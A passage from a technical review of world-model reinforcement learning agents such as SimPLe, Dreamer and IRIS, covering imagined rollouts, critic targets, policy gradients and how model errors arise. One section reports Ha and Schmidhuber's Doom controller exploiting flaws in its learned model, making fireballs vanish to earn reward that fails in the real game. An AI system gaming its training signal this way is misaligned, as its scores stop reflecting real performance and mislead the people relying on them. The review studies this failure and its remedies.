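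Dreamer-CDP's score fell to 3.2% without the new prediction and to 6.3% without the KL terms, so it needs both. Blocking gradients from the reward predictor lowered the score less, to 12.7%. As in Dreamer, most of what the model learns about the world comes from predicting observations, though no longer as pixels.

*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) introduces NE-Dreamer, which combines next-step prediction with R2-Dreamer's loss. A Transformer takes the history of latent states and actions and predicts the encoder's vector for the next image. Bredis and colleagues argue that matching the current image is not enough when an agent has to remember things it can no longer see, because that loss does not require the latent state to be useful for later steps.

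NE-Dreamer was tested on four tasks in DMLab, a set of three-dimensional environments, where the agent must remember objects and room layouts. After 50 million steps, it scored well above DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro on all four. On standard control tasks it matched DreamerV3, as R2-Dreamer had.

NE-Dreamer's gain depends on both its additional Transformer and next-step prediction. When Bredis and colleagues kept the Transformer but trained it to match the current image, nearly all of the gain disappeared. Removing the Transformer and keeping next-step prediction also hurt performance badly. All the world models in this comparison had 12 million parameters, while Hafner and colleagues use 200 million for DreamerV3 on DMLab. A larger DreamerV3 might have room for both the scenery and the objects it needs to remember.

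Bredis and colleagues also trained decoders on the finished models, without changing the latent states, to see what each model had retained. The objects that mattered for the task stayed in place over time in the images decoded from NE-Dreamer, but appeared briefly and then faded in those from DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer.

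## Training the policy on imagined rollouts

Once the world model makes usable predictions, the actor and critic can train on its imagined rollouts instead of in the game. DreamerV1 and DreamerV2 keep the model's weights fixed during this training. Otherwise, training could raise the imagined rewards by making the model's predictions more optimistic instead of improving the policy.

### Where rollouts start and how long they last

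SimPLe starts each imagined rollout from a random moment in its recordings of real play, then runs the policy inside the model for 50 steps. It runs 16 of these rollouts in parallel. On Seaquest, Kaiser and colleagues compared this with a version that used 1,000-step rollouts and no random starts, and that version did much worse. The test covered only one game, and it changed the starting points and the rollout length together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

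The Dreamer agents start their imagined rollouts from latent states that the world model computes during its training, one for every step in a batch of recordings. DreamerV3's batches have 16 sequences of 64 steps, which gives 1,024 possible starting points. Over 200 million frames of an Atari game, DreamerV2 received 50 million real screens and imagined 468 billion latent states, more than 9,000 for each screen.

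IRIS samples a recorded frame and begins the Transformer's sequence with its tokens. The policy has its own recurrent memory, which IRIS first fills by running the policy network over the previous 20 frames. In the algorithm that Micheli and colleagues give, the Transformer does not receive those earlier frames, so its first prediction is made without information that a single frame does not show, such as which way a ball is moving.

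Imagined rollouts may start from states that old policies reached, but the current policy chooses every action after that. This makes learning simpler than it is for a model-free agent that learns from a replay buffer, which has to account for older policies having chosen the recorded actions.

In Atari, where a step lasts four frames, Dreamer's 15 steps are one second of play, IRIS's 20 steps are 1.3 seconds and SimPLe's 50 steps are 3.3 seconds. DreamerV1 used only 10 steps for its few experiments with discrete actions. A longer rollout shows more of an action's consequences but gives the model's errors more time to build up. SimPLe did slightly worse with 100 steps than with 50.

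A rollout may also run past the end of an episode. IRIS samples a prediction of whether the episode has ended and stops the rollout if it has. DreamerV1 and DreamerV2 continue to the horizon but scale each step's weight by the predicted probability that the episode has lasted that long. If the model predicts a 10% chance of ending at each of three steps, the steps after them get 0.9³, or about 73%, of their usual weight.

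### What the policy sees

SimPLe's policy receives the last four generated frames, as it would receive four real ones in the game. Because the model replaces the emulator, any standard learning method works without changes. But the policy has to learn to interpret images from scratch, even though the world model has already learned a good deal about them. Kaiser and colleagues suggested that future work use the model's internal representation as the policy's input.

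Dreamer's policy takes the latent state as input. This state consists of the recurrent state h and the code z, and it already summarises what the model has seen so far, so the actor and critic don't need to process images or have a memory of their own. In DreamerV2 they have about 1 million parameters each, compared with 20 million for the world model. However, the finished agent has to keep running the encoder and the recurrent network as it plays, because the policy can't take screen images as input.

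IRIS's policy processes reconstructed frames with a convolutional network followed by a recurrent layer of 512 units. The actor and critic share everything except their last layer. Micheli and colleagues think the policy could probably use the Transformer's internal representations instead. STORM and TWM give some support to this idea, since both use compact codes, but the two papers differ on whether the Transformer's own state helps.

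### Rewards beyond the horizon

An agent that counted only the rewards within a rollout would ignore anything that happens later. How much it would miss depends on the horizon and on the discount factor γ. If rewards came at a steady rate forever, the share of the total discounted reward that lies beyond a horizon of H steps would be γᴴ:

| Agent | Horizon H | γ | Share beyond the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
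| SimPLe | 50 | 0.95 | 8% |
| DreamerV1 | 15 | 0.99 | 86% |
| IRIS | 20 | 0.995 | 90% |
| DreamerV3 | 15 | 0.997 | 96% |

SimPLe discounts distant rewards heavily, so its rollouts cover most of the return that its policy is trained to maximise. It still adds the critic's estimate to the reward at the last step. In the other agents, most of the value has to come from the critic, which allows a policy that plans minutes ahead to learn from rollouts of about a second. This requires value to pass back from state to state. If a rollout ends in a state to which the critic assigns a high value, its estimates for the earlier states rise too, and later rollouts that end in those states pass the value back further.

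### The lambda-return

An agent can estimate the value of an imagined state in several ways. It can take one predicted reward and add the critic's estimate for the next state, or it can add up many predicted rewards before turning to the critic. The lambda-return blends all these estimates. In the notation of the DreamerV3 paper by Hafner and colleagues, it is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁ ], with R_T = v_T at the last step

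Here r is the predicted reward, c is the flag for whether the episode continues, v is the critic's estimate, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent works backwards from the end of the rollout. The DreamerV2 and IRIS papers use vₜ₊₁ instead of vₜ, which is the more natural reading because the bracketed term is meant to estimate the rewards from step t + 1 onwards.

Suppose a rollout has rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the episode continues throughout, and the critic gives every state a value of 0.5, so that the choice of index makes no difference. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95:

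- R₄ = 0.5
- R₃ = 1 + 0.99 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 1.495
- R₂ = 0 + 0.99 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1.495) ≈ 1.431
- R₁ = 0 + 0.99 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1.431) ≈ 1.370

With λ = 0, R₁ would be 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and the reward two steps later would have no effect on it until the critic learned to predict that reward. With λ = 1, R₁ would be about 1.465, and the critic would matter only at the end of the rollout. All three Dreamer versions and IRIS use λ = 0.95, which favours long estimates. In a 15-step rollout, the estimate that uses all 15 rewards gets 49% of the weight at the first state.

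The lambda-return is also the target for training the critic. DreamerV1, DreamerV2 and IRIS minimise the squared difference between the critic's output and the target, while DreamerV3 uses its twohot loss. Because the target contains the critic's own estimates, errors in those estimates can feed back into its training. DreamerV1 computes the targets with the current critic. To limit this feedback, DreamerV2 uses an older copy of the critic, which it refreshes every 100 updates. DreamerV3 uses the current critic but adds a loss that keeps its outputs close to those of a copy whose weights are a slowly moving average of its own.

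### What the critic contributed to DreamerV1

In the first Dreamer paper, Hafner and colleagues tested the agent on 20 simulated control tasks, with camera images as input and a maximum score of about 1,000. After 5 million steps, DreamerV1 averaged 823 and PlaNet averaged 332. D4PG, a strong model-free agent, averaged 786 after 100 million steps.

| Task | DreamerV1 | PlaNet | D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|
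| Walker Walk | 962 | 945 | 968 |
| Finger Spin | 499 | 495 | 986 |
| Hopper Stand | 924 | 6 | 930 |
| Acrobot Swingup | 365 | 3 | 92 |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse | 812 | 1 | 482 |
| Mean | 823 | 332 | 786 |

D4PG's mean covers only 18 tasks, because it has no scores for the two tasks with a four-legged robot. On those 18 tasks DreamerV1 averages 814, so its lead is a little smaller than it looks. D4PG scores higher on 12 of the 18, often narrowly, and DreamerV1's higher average comes from large leads on a few difficult tasks. The stronger result is that DreamerV1 reached this level with a twentieth of D4PG's data.

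PlaNet came close to DreamerV1 at walking, where an agent can do well by reacting to what is about to happen. It failed almost completely at tasks such as swinging up a pole, where early movements bring reward only much later. The comparison may be slightly unfair to PlaNet, because Hafner and colleagues repeated each action twice on every task, whereas the original PlaNet varied the number by task.

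To find out why PlaNet fell behind, *Dream to Control* compared DreamerV1, PlaNet's planning, and an actor trained only on the rewards within the rollout, each at different horizons. DreamerV1 did well even with short horizons and was less sensitive to their length than the alternatives. At a horizon of 20 steps, it beat both on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other 4.

The actor without a critic trained in imagination just as DreamerV1 did, but like the planner, it considered rewards only over a short horizon. It succeeded only at tasks that reward quick reactions. DreamerV1's advantage over PlaNet on the harder tasks therefore probably comes mainly from its critic rather than its trained policy.

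### PPO, model gradients and REINFORCE

SimPLe trains its policy with PPO, which treats the world model as a black box. PPO collects a batch of rollouts and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. It uses each batch for several updates. To limit how much these change the policy, it stops pushing an action's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, typically 20%. In a normal pass of the training loop, SimPLe runs 16 parallel games of 50 steps and repeats this 1,000 times, for a total of 800,000 imagined steps.

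DreamerV1 makes use of the fact that its world model is a neural network. An action affects the next latent state, which affects the predicted reward and the critic's estimate, and every link in this chain has a gradient. For a single step, with s′ as the next state:

change in return per change in a = (∂r/∂s′ + γ ∂v/∂s′) × ∂s′/∂a

DreamerV1 applies this across the whole rollout. It samples actions with the same reparameterisation it uses for its codes, a = tanh(μ + σ × ε), so the gradient continues through the action into the actor's weights. For a robot with 12 motors, the gradient shows which way to adjust each motor's command. DreamerV1 can also use a simpler critic, which rates only states, because its model predicts the result of each action. A model-free agent such as D4PG has no such model, so its critic has to rate every action in every state.

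IRIS and DreamerV3 use REINFORCE, as does DreamerV2 for Atari. Leaving out DreamerV3's scaling of returns, the loss is

L = −Σ [ sg(Rₜ − vₜ) ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + η H(π) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and sg stops the gradient. The difference Rₜ − vₜ, called the advantage, measures how much better the outcome was than the critic expected. In the example above, the critic predicted 0.5 for every state, so the advantages of the three actions are 0.870, 0.931 and 0.995, and all three become more likely. The first action may have had nothing to do with the reward, and only many further rollouts can reveal that.

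H is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy term rewards the policy for staying random, so that it keeps exploring. The coefficient η sets the weight of this term, and IRIS uses 0.001.

### Bias and variance

REINFORCE gives an unbiased gradient, meaning one that is correct on average, but the gradient has high variance because REINFORCE weights each action by all the rewards that follow, which also depend on later actions and chance. Subtracting the critic's estimate reduces the variance without adding bias, because the estimate does not depend on the chosen action.

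Gradients through the model have lower variance because they follow the effect of each action directly. They can be unbiased in DreamerV1, where codes and actions are continuous, but they are biased in DreamerV2 because its categorical codes require straight-through gradients. They can also become unstable over a long chain of steps. If each step multiplies the gradient by 1.5, it grows more than 400-fold over 15 steps.

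An agent with a world model can generate as many imagined rollouts as its computer has time for, and averaging over more of them reduces variance but not bias. Micheli and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing a method as simple as REINFORCE. Neither estimator corrects mistakes in the world model, however, so REINFORCE is unbiased only for the imagined game.

The DreamerV2 paper by Hafner and colleagues allows a mixture of the two methods. The actor's loss at each step is

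−ρ sg(Rₜ − vₜ) ln π(aₜ | sₜ) − (1 − ρ)Rₜ − η H(π)

The actor learns only by REINFORCE when ρ = 1 and only by gradients through the model when ρ = 0. Hafner and colleagues found that REINFORCE worked substantially better for Atari, so they used ρ = 1 there. They found that model gradients worked substantially better for continuous control, so they used ρ = 0 for those tasks.

The agent in their ablation on 55 Atari games mixed the two. The table shows on how many games the score changed when they removed one part of the mixture:

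| Version | Better | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE only | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Model gradients only | 5 | 44 | 6 |

Removing REINFORCE also lowered the median human-normalised score from 1.64 to 0.69. Model gradients contributed much less overall, although combining them with REINFORCE substantially improved performance in James Bond and Seaquest. Hafner and colleagues suspect that straight-through gradients are too biased to use on their own.

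Bias can't be the whole explanation, because DreamerV2's codes are categorical in continuous control too, and the biased gradients worked better there. The type of action may matter more. Trying out actions works well with a joystick, which has at most 18, but many motors allow too many combinations to try, so it helps to know which way to adjust each motor.

DreamerV3 nevertheless uses REINFORCE for both discrete and continuous actions, so users have one fewer setting to choose for each domain. It still does well on continuous control, which shows that REINFORCE is good enough for these tasks when the rest of the agent works well. Many other parts of the agent changed at the same time, so the results don't show that REINFORCE is now the better method.

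### Return normalisation

In REINFORCE, the right weight η for the entropy term relative to the advantage depends on the size of the rewards. If η suits a game with returns from 0 to 1, the entropy term would have little effect in a game with returns from 0 to 1,000, because the advantages would be about a thousand times larger. The policy might then settle on one strategy before exploring others.

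DreamerV3 uses the same η of 0.0003 everywhere and rescales the advantages instead. It divides them by max(1, S), where

S = moving average of (95th percentile of returns − 5th percentile of returns)

The percentiles come from the lambda-returns in the current batch, and the moving average keeps S from jumping between batches. Dividing by S fits most returns into a range about 1 wide. The returns don't need to be shifted to start at 0, because subtracting a constant from all of them does not change the actor's gradient on average.

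Using percentiles keeps rare outliers from distorting the scale. If 99 returns lie between 0 and 10 and one is 1,000, the full range is about 1,000, and dividing by it would shrink the differences between ordinary returns to at most 0.01. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile stays below 10. Hafner and colleagues note that such outliers are common in randomised environments, where some episodes offer much higher returns than others.

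The floor of 1 matters when rewards are sparse. Before the agent finds its first reward, all true returns are 0, and the estimates differ only because of small errors in the networks. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.001, dividing by it would enlarge them a thousandfold, and the actor would learn from noise as if it were a real difference in return. The enlarged noise could outweigh the entropy term and stop the agent from exploring when it most needs to. DreamerV3 divides by 1 instead, so the errors stay at about 0.001 and the policy remains close to random until real rewards appear.

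PPO implementations often normalise advantages to a fixed size. This has the same weakness, because it gives returns the same weight relative to exploration even when no reward is within reach. Another common method adjusts η automatically to hold the policy's entropy at a chosen level. Hafner and colleagues found that policies trained this way explore slowly when rewards are sparse and reach lower scores when rewards are frequent. They could not find settings for any of these alternatives that worked in all their domains.

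The floor relies on meaningful rewards not being extremely small. With 18 actions, the entropy is at most ln 18, or about 2.9, so the entropy term is worth at most about 0.0009 per step. An environment whose returns differ by less than that would still need larger rewards, which are easy to arrange for most tasks.

### Training the critic on real rewards

A critic that learns only from imagined rewards repeats the reward predictor's mistakes. If the model fails to predict a rare reward, no imagined rollout contains it, and the critic never learns that the states leading to it are valuable. DreamerV3 therefore also trains the critic on recorded trajectories, with a weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for imagined ones.

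The recorded rewards are real, but an older policy may have earned them, and the critic has to estimate what the current policy would achieve. DreamerV3 therefore starts imagined rollouts from the recorded states and uses the lambda-return at the start of each rollout to estimate what the current policy would collect from that state. It then computes new lambda-returns along the recorded trajectory from the real rewards, using these estimates in place of the critic's values.

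This only partly solves the problem, because with λ at 0.95 the new targets still depend heavily on what the older policy did. That may be one reason for the lower weight. Hafner and colleagues recommend the extra loss for environments where rewards are hard to predict. It is unlikely to help much where the reward predictor is already accurate.

### Planning instead of a trained policy

An agent with a good model could plan each move as it goes, as PlaNet does, instead of training a policy. Planning should help in situations that a trained policy has rarely practised, and EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 show that agents that plan can perform very well.

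However, planning from scratch is impractical in most of these environments. With 18 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, there are 18¹⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁸, possible sequences, so a planner needs a way to choose which to try. As PlaNet's failures show, it also needs an estimate of the reward that would follow the last step. MuZero and EfficientZero train two networks alongside the model for this, one to suggest actions and one to estimate values. TD-MPC2 also trains a policy and a critic. The strongest planners therefore add search to a trained policy rather than replace it.

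Whether the search is worth adding depends partly on time. PlaNet took 11 hours to train per million steps and DreamerV1 took 3, in part because PlaNet had to plan every action. Hafner and colleagues describe MuZero's tree search as effective but difficult to run in parallel. A board-game program usually has time for a long search, but a robot that has to react many times a second may not.

Search also doesn't guarantee a better agent. With the same two hours of Atari play, MuZero reached a mean human-normalised score of 0.56, while IRIS, which doesn't search, reached 1.05. MuZero was not designed for so little data, and EfficientZero did far better with the same kind of search after improving how the model learns. The quality of the model and the critic seems to matter at least as much as whether the agent searches or acts directly. The IRIS and DreamerV2 papers both suggest adding search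 to an agent trained in imagination. The latest Dreamer agent, Dreamer 4, still trains its policy inside the world model.

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues propose skipping both planning and imagination. They gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the source code of an environment and asked it to write a program that plays well. Codex could test and revise its programs over up to 1,600 episodes in the environment. The finished program then acted on the same observations as the reinforcement learning agents, with no further help from the language model.

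The programs solved all four grid-world tasks and beat DreamerV3 on two versions of LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. On the version without wind, they reached a target score after about 20,000 steps, compared with 1.1 million for DreamerV3. DreamerV3 ended with higher scores on the two BipedalWalker tasks, which require precise control of a two-legged robot. The programs also did worse than several learning methods at controlling simulated bodies and robot hands from recorded data.

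Reading the source code mattered less than the paper's title suggests. When Zhang and colleagues gave Codex only task descriptions and public documentation, its programs still solved all the grid worlds and scored slightly higher on LunarLander than they did with the source code. The source code helped most on the standard BipedalWalker task, where it raised the average score from 236 to 296. Much of the success therefore seems to come from the language model's prior knowledge and its ability to learn from a few tests.

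The results provide little evidence about whether an agent should plan or train in imagination with a learned world model. A programmer cannot read the rules of a game from a neural network's weights, and SimPLe, Dreamer and IRIS are meant for situations where nobody has written those rules down. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could write the initial policy and reinforcement learning could then improve it. They do not conclude that reinforcement learning is unnecessary in general.

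## How model errors arise, and how they show

A policy trained in imagination learns to do whatever earns reward in the world model. If the model is wrong about a situation, the policy may learn a trick that works only in imagination, or it may never practise a skill that the real game requires.

### A policy that exploits its model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained an agent for Take Cover, a scenario in the game Doom where the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 episodes counts as solving the task.

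The agent has three parts. An autoencoder compresses each frame into a code of 64 numbers. A recurrent network predicts the next code and whether the player dies. A controller with only 1,088 weights computes the action from the current code and the recurrent network's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained the first two parts on them. They then trained the controller entirely inside the model with an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of the weights and moves towards those that keep the player alive longest.

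In early experiments, the controller learned to exploit the model in two ways that don't work in the real game. It moved so that the model's monsters never fired during some rollouts, and when a fireball did begin to form, it moved in a way that made the fireball vanish.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the model more random. At each step, the recurrent network assigns probabilities to several possible outcomes, and the model samples one. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the sampling is. The usual definition raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10% chance of firing, a temperature of 1.15 raises that chance to about 13%, while a temperature of 0.1 lowers it to about one in 3.5 billion.

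They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game. The table gives mean survival times and standard deviations:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
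| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At τ = 0.1 the controller survived almost to the limit in the model, but did no better than random play in the real game. Anyone choosing a controller by its score in the model would have picked the worst one. According to the longer version of the paper, the monsters never fired at this temperature, whatever the agent did, so the controller had no fireballs to practise on. Strictly speaking, it did not exploit the model, unlike the controller that made fireballs vanish, which had found a flaw in the model during training.

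Raising the world model's temperature makes its flaws less reliable, so a policy gains less by depending on them. But too much randomness makes the game too hard to learn, and finding the best setting requires tests in the real game, which add to the real experience that learning in imagination is meant to reduce.

Ha and Schmidhuber suspect that their controller exploited the model's errors so easily because it could read the model's memory, which is like giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. Dreamer's policy also reads its model's recurrent state, while the policies of SimPLe and IRIS see only generated frames. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their model only once, on random play, so it never received data from the policy that exploited its errors. The later agents keep collecting data in the real environment, where a trick that works only in the model fails, and they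 train the model on that failure. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes the same remedy in World-VLA-Loop, a method for training robot policies. The method feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

### Drifting on its own predictions

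During ordinary training, a world model predicts the next step from real data, but in imagination it uses its own last prediction as input. A small mistake makes that input slightly unlike anything in the training data, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. Through this process, known as compounding error, the rollout gradually drifts from the real game.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the error can become. They assume that, for every state and action, the predicted outcomes lie within an average distance Δ of the real ones. They also assume that one step can increase the distance between two states by at most a fixed factor, the Lipschitz constant. Taking K as the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's, the error after n steps of a fixed action sequence is at most

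Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

With Δ = 0.01, the limits for a rollout of Dreamer's length and one of SimPLe's are:

| K | After 15 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 455 |

A model's accuracy over a single step is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy over a long rollout. Errors fade when states tend to converge, as when a swinging pendulum comes to rest, but even an excellent model soon goes wrong when small differences grow. This happens at moments in many games, such as Pong, where a one-pixel difference in the paddle's position can decide whether the ball bounces back or the opponent scores.

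SimPLe uses scheduled sampling to address the problem. While training the model, Kaiser and colleagues randomly replace some real input frames with the model's own predictions from the previous step. The target is still the real next frame, so the model learns to recover from its mistakes. The probability of replacement rises steadily to 100% around the middle of the first pass of the training loop. Their ablations don't include a version without scheduled sampling, so its contribution is unknown.

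They did test the length of the rollouts. The counts in the table come from their comparison of seven configurations over 26 games:

| Rollout length | Games with the best score of the seven | Games with at least the median score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 4 | 19 |
| 50 steps | 8 | 16 |
| 100 steps | 0 | 14 |

Rollouts of 25 and 50 steps gave similar results, and those of 100 steps did somewhat worse, probably because of compounding error. The difference was large in a few games, such as Road Runner, where the average score was 5,169 with 50 steps and 722 with 100. Overall, though, the choice of model mattered much more than rollout length.

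Restarting from recorded states also limits drift, since every restart puts the model back on real data. In the Seaquest test described earlier, the model without random starts ran on its own output for 20 times as long as usual, which may be one reason its policy did so much worse.

Other remedies adapt to the error instead of using a fixed rollout length. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes an agent that sets its rollout length according to the model's uncertainty. It also describes models that predict a whole trajectory at once, so they don't have to take their own predictions as input. *MEND* (2026) tries to repair predictions while the model is running, without retraining it. It detects whether a predicted latent state is wrong, then locates the faulty parts and corrects only those. This is feasible because a small share of the tokens accounts for much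 of the total error.

### Harmless and harmful mistakes in the picture

The most common failure that Kaiser and colleagues saw in SimPLe's models involved very small but important objects. In Atlantis and Battle Zone, bullets tended to disappear from the predicted frames, and a policy cannot learn to dodge or aim bullets that are missing from the frames it trains on. SimPLe scored 4,031 in Battle Zone, not far above random play (2,360) and well below the human reference (37,188). In Private Eye, the player jumps from one scene to another, and the model struggled to replace the whole picture at once.

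Some errors that look serious had little effect on the learned policy. SimPLe's model sometimes split the ball in two in Pong and Bowling, but its Pong policy scored 12.8, close to the human reference of 14.6. The model also showed a bird too early in Crazy Climber and the wrong number of opponents in Kung Fu Master. Ha and Schmidhuber's model similarly got the number of monsters wrong, yet the controller trained at temperature τ = 1.15 did well in the real game.

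How serious a model error is depends on whether it changes which actions are good. If the model adds a second ball, the player still has to move the paddle to a ball, so the policy practises the right skill. But if a bullet vanishes, standing still becomes as safe as dodging. Pixel error is therefore a poor guide to how serious a mistake is, since an extra ball changes as many pixels as a missing one. The main remedy for lost detail is to represent each frame in more detail, for example by using more tokens in IRIS or full images, as DIAMOND does.

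### Events the model has never seen

A model can also be wrong because its training data do not cover a situation. *Recurrent Environment Simulators* (2017) gives two examples from models that people could play. In a driving game, the recorded agent was nearly always accelerating, so when a person let go of the controls in the learned game, the car slowed a little but did not stop. In Freeway, the score flashes shortly before the game resets. The recorded agent always had more than 20 points by then. When a human player had only 14, the model could not draw the score correctly, although the flashing and the reset still came at the right time.

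These gaps are especially troublesome when the policy learns only in imagination. Micheli and colleagues describe a double exploration problem in IRIS. The agent first has to encounter something new in the real game often enough for the world model to learn it. The policy then has to encounter it again in imagination before it can learn to use it.

To leave the first level of Frostbite, the player has to build an igloo and then return to it from the bottom of the screen. Random actions rarely achieve this, so the model learns little about later levels. IRIS scored 259, compared with 65 for random play and 4,335 for the human reference. A hundred times as much real experience raised the score only to 290, although Micheli and colleagues also made only a fiftieth as many training updates per real step.

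Krull has more varied levels than Frostbite, but players move between them often, so the training data cover each one. IRIS scored 6,616 on Krull, well above the human reference score of 2,666 and higher than any other agent in the comparison. A game's variety seems to matter less than how easily an unskilled player can reach each part of it.

The other agents' scores in Frostbite partly support this explanation. Three model-free agents (CURL, DrQ and SPR) scored between 1,014 and 1,227, while SimPLe scored 237. But MuZero and EfficientZero, whose policies do not learn from imagined rollouts, also scored below 300, so double exploration cannot fully explain why agents with learned models do badly in this game.

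Several remedies try to collect or use data more deliberately:

- **Curiosity.** Ha and Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for reaching real situations that the model predicts badly. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which builds on Dreamer 4, uses predictors of the model's errors in this way. With the data they helped to collect, a model with 350 million parameters adapted to unfamiliar environments from as few as 50 trajectories each.
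- **Balanced data.** The same paper reports that sampling the training data evenly across tasks removed a substantial part of the errors without any new data.
- **Optimism.** *Optimistic World Models* (2026) changes the loss of DreamerV3 and STORM so that transitions that turn out better than expected become more probable in the model. The policy then practises reaching rewards that are still rare in the data. This is deliberately the kind of bias that Dreamer avoids by freezing the model during policy training, so the agent needs real experience to correct false hopes.

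### Why Freeway scores range from 0 to 33

In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a road and scores only on reaching the other side. Cars knock the chicken back, so a random policy will almost certainly never score within the Atari 100k budget. If the data contains no rewards, the reward predictor cannot learn when the player scores, and it predicts no reward in any imagined rollout.

| Agent | Freeway score |
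|---|---|
| Random policy | 0 |
| Human reference | 29.6 |
| SimPLe | 16.7 |
| IRIS | 31.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 0 |
| STORM | 0 |
| DyMoDreamer | 6.4 |
| DIAMOND | 33 |

*DyMoDreamer* (2025), which introduces the agent of that name, lists the last four scores. IRIS used a special setting for this game, so its higher score does not necessarily mean that its world model is far better than DreamerV3's. Micheli and colleagues lowered the policy's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.01. An untrained policy then keeps repeating the action it slightly prefers instead of wandering, and at some point that action is "up". Once the agent had received a few rewards, the world model learned to predict them.

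The comparison therefore reflects differences in exploration more than differences in world models. But a low temperature does not always produce a high score, since DyMoDreamer used 0.0001 and scored only 6.4.

SimPLe needed no special setting, but its results varied greatly. It averaged 16.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 15.7, which suggests that some runs were nearly perfect and others failed completely. Kaiser and colleagues think that in the failed runs the policy stopped exploring too early, so the model received too little data about the far side of the road. In such a model, the chicken could disappear as it moved up. Under one final policy, the chicken walked to the second lane and waited for a car to hit it.

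### How far imagined and real returns can differ

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, give a limit on the gap between the return a policy earns in the model and the return it earns in reality. Their result rests on these assumptions:

- The environment, the model and the policy are deterministic.
- The model's next state is never more than ε_dyn from the true one, and its reward is never off by more than ε_rew, in any state and for any action.
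- The next state, the reward and the policy's action all change smoothly with their inputs, with Lipschitz constants L_f, L_r and L_π.
- γ L_f (1 + L_π) is less than 1.

The gap is then at most

ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γ L_r (1 + L_π) / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π)) ]

The first term adds up the reward error over all future steps. The second comes from comparing the real and imagined trajectories. At each step the model adds a new error of up to ε_dyn, and the existing distance between the two states grows by a factor of up to L_f (1 + L_π). The factor includes L_π because the policy receives a slightly wrong state, so its action is slightly wrong too. Multiplying the distance by L_r (1 + L_π) turns it into a difference in reward.

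For example, let γ = 0.9, L_f = L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1. An error of 0.01 in the reward can then change the return by at most 0.1, while an error of 0.01 in the dynamics can change it by about 0.42. With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, the same reward error could change the return by up to 3.3. The last assumption would also require L_f (1 + L_π) to stay below 1.003, so differences between states could hardly grow. Many games break this condition, and Timor and colleagues leave that case open. A lower γ reduces the effect of model errors, and Kaiser and colleagues use this to explain why SimPLe did slightly better with 0.95 than with 0.99.

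This worst-case limit held in all 525 small artificial problems on which Timor and colleagues tested it, but it was typically about 65 times the actual gap. It is more useful for showing which errors matter than for predicting a particular agent's performance. It also assumes that imagined trajectories go on forever, but the agents compared here stop after 15 to 50 steps and rely on a critic.

The result extends that of Asadi and colleagues, who assumed that the true reward was known. An older line of analysis compares probabilities instead of distances, and needs no smoothness. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, prove that the real return is at least the imagined return minus

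2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ)

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m measures the model's error on data from the policy that collected them, and ε_π measures how far the new policy has moved from that one. The limit is very weak over long horizons because it divides by the square of 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, an ε_m of 0.01 and no change in the policy, it allows a gap of 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this growth to training models on prediction error alone, and describes limiting the Lipschitz constant as one remedy. But Timor and colleagues warn that a smoother model may make larger errors at each step, which could cancel the benefit.

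Janner and colleagues also analysed short rollouts that start from real states. The formula they derived gives an optimal length of zero, which means not using the model. They suspected that the formula was too pessimistic about new policies, so they trained models on data from one policy and measured the errors as the policy changed. The error rose, but more slowly for models trained on more data. When they put the measured rate into the formula, short rollouts became worthwhile if the model was accurate enough. Their agent, MBPO, uses such rollouts and draws each prediction from a model picked at random from a group, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one model's flaws.

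Reward errors can be random or systematic. Timor and colleagues show that random reward noise with an average of zero leaves the REINFORCE gradient correct on average, and that more rollouts reduce the variance it adds. A systematic reward error can bias the gradient however many rollouts the agent averages. A trained reward predictor tends to repeat the same mistake in the same situation, so its errors are mostly systematic.

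### Checks for a trained agent

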